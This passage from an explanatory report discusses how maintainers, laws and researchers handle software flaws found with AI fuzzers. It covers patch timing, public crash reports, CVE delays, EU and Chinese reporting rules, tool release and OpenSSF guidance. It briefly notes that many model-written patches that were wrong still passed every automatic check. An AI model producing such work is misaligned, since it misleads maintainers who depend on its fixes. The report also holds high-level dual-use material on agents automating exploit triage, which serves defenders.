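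A quick release leaves less time for testing. Suppose the greeting-card maintainer ships a length check within an hour, and it blocks every message with accented letters. Users may go back to the vulnerable version or put off the next update. The risk is greater when a model writes the patch, given how many wrong patches passed every automatic check in Team Atlanta's test.

Public review catches some of these mistakes but also shows attackers the fix before users can install it. The cohttp fix was open for discussion before its release, and Madhavapeddy says a release normally follows within a week or two. A maintainer could instead test the fix privately and publish it together with the update. Attackers wouldn't see the fix early, but fewer people would check the code. Private testing seems better for a serious flaw with an obvious fix, though a complicated fix may need the extra reviewers.

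Another option is to switch off the faulty feature while the maintainer tests a proper repair. Silvanovich recommends that companies prepare for such emergencies, since attackers may find a flaw before defenders do. The greeting-card company could block cards with messages for a few days, which would annoy users but protect them.

The assignment of CVE numbers can fall behind too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this year (quoted in Willison, August 2026). He says getting a CVE number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so rclone releases fixes before the number arrives. A company that relies on CVE numbers to spot urgent updates could miss such a fix for weeks.

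### Crash records that anyone can read

Some projects publish crashes before anyone has fixed them. Google's syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel continuously, emails crash reports to public mailing lists and posts them on a public website, often with a small program that reproduces the crash. OSS-Fuzz instead keeps its findings private until it has confirmed a fix or 90 days have passed.

Public reporting lets any kernel developer work on a bug, test a repair or notice that two reports have the same cause. It also avoids the work of keeping reports secret. Stanley's projects already kept reports private for at most 90 days, but by April their procedures were "bursting at the seams" (Stanley). Anyone can run the free fuzzer behind syzbot, so hiding its results would not hide the bugs from a determined attacker.

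But an attacker who reads syzbot's website doesn't have to run the fuzzer or work out how to reproduce the crash. The number of reports used to give some protection, since finding the dangerous ones took an expert. Tools such as SyzScope automated some of that work, and agents can now automate much more of it. Publicity doesn't guarantee a repair, since many of the flaws from OpenAI's Linux run were already being discussed publicly.

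The kernel has thousands of contributors, many of them paid, so a public report has a fair chance of reaching someone who can fix the flaw. A library with two volunteers may get no help from publishing its crashes, while attackers can scan them automatically. Keeping reports private for a limited time suits such a library better. OSS-Fuzz lets each project choose who receives its private reports, so the maintainers can add a few trusted volunteers without making the reports public.

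### When the law requires a report

From September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A company must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of them, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

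A new crash from a fuzzer doesn't trigger this reporting duty, because nobody has used it in an attack. Volunteers who don't sell their software are also exempt. From December 2027, however, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could help volunteers more than the reporting rules do, because volunteers often lack the time to write fixes.

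While the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws, which intelligence agencies could use and hackers could steal. The final version lets a national cybersecurity team delay sharing a report with other countries for security reasons. It also requires reports only for flaws that are being exploited, which keeps the list short, though every flaw on it already works in attacks.

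China's 2021 rule covers far more flaws because it applies whether or not anyone has exploited them. Makers of network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

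A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports could reach organizations linked to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by China-based hackers. That inference rests partly on timing and doesn't prove that any particular attack began with a mandatory report. Still, better search tools would give the ministry more unfixed flaws, because companies would find more flaws that they had to report before they could fix them.

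A private company's store of unreported flaws could also be stolen. Anthropic, for example, holds thousands of confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported. Its public ledger doesn't reveal them, but a thief who copied the underlying files would get descriptions of the flaws and steps to reproduce them. Reporting flaws sooner would leave less to steal but would add to the maintainers' backlog.

### Publishing the tools

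Researchers who build fuzzers also have to decide how much of their work to publish. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) describes a model-guided fuzzer for compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a computer can run. The fuzzer found 119 distinct failures in the GCC and Clang compilers, and developers had confirmed 80 of them.

In their ethics statement, the researchers say their main concern is dual use, since attackers could use the same methods to find flaws. They looked only for failures, did not develop exploits, and reported new problems to the developers. They accept that some risk remains but think the benefits outweigh it. They released the tool, its prompt templates and the exact settings for their experiments, along with a public list of the failures that links to the developers' bug trackers.

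Full release is easy to defend in this case. Programmers mostly run compilers on code they trust, so crashing one seldom gives an outsider access to anything. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested FunFuzz only on compilers, but its design isn't specific to them. The same release would need more thought if the tool had found flaws in office firewalls.

Gondar instead controls access to its benchmark of Java vulnerabilities. This makes the benchmark harder for attackers to use and may keep the answers out of future models' training data, but other researchers can't freely check Gondar's results.

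The best argument for publishing a complete tool is that defenders with little money can use it. Other researchers can also find mistakes in the published results, such as a comparison against a weak baseline. Well-funded attackers can often rebuild a tool from its description, so withholding the code mainly stops people with less skill or money. DARPA accepted this trade-off when it had the AIxCC finalists release their systems as open source.

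However, those less skilled people include criminals, and the risk grows when the tool does more of the attacker's work. A tool that writes fuzzing harnesses helps maintainers a lot, and an attacker would still have to build an exploit. A system that produces finished exploits leaves the attacker much less to do. Researchers can reasonably publish harness-writing tools in full. For systems that produce exploits, they could publish the results and let other groups check the system under controlled access.

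### Guidance for people who fix software

In October 2026 OpenSSF released a free, non-binding guide, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*. In the announcement, OpenSSF (2026) tells developers not to wait for the best models, because a short request to a reasonably good one, with a hint about where to look, can already work well.

The guide recommends finding flaws and confirming them in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. It also recommends repeating the search with several methods until new runs stop finding anything useful. AFuzz's uneven results support that advice, though repeated searches cost money and produce more findings to check.

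Developers should run the AI in a sandbox, require a person's approval for risky actions and keep a way to shut it down. They should also test every AI-written patch and have a person review it. OpenSSF suggests turning each fixed flaw into a permanent test or fuzzing harness. The greeting-card maintainer could keep the three crashing cards and test every new version with them, to catch a later change that removes the length check.
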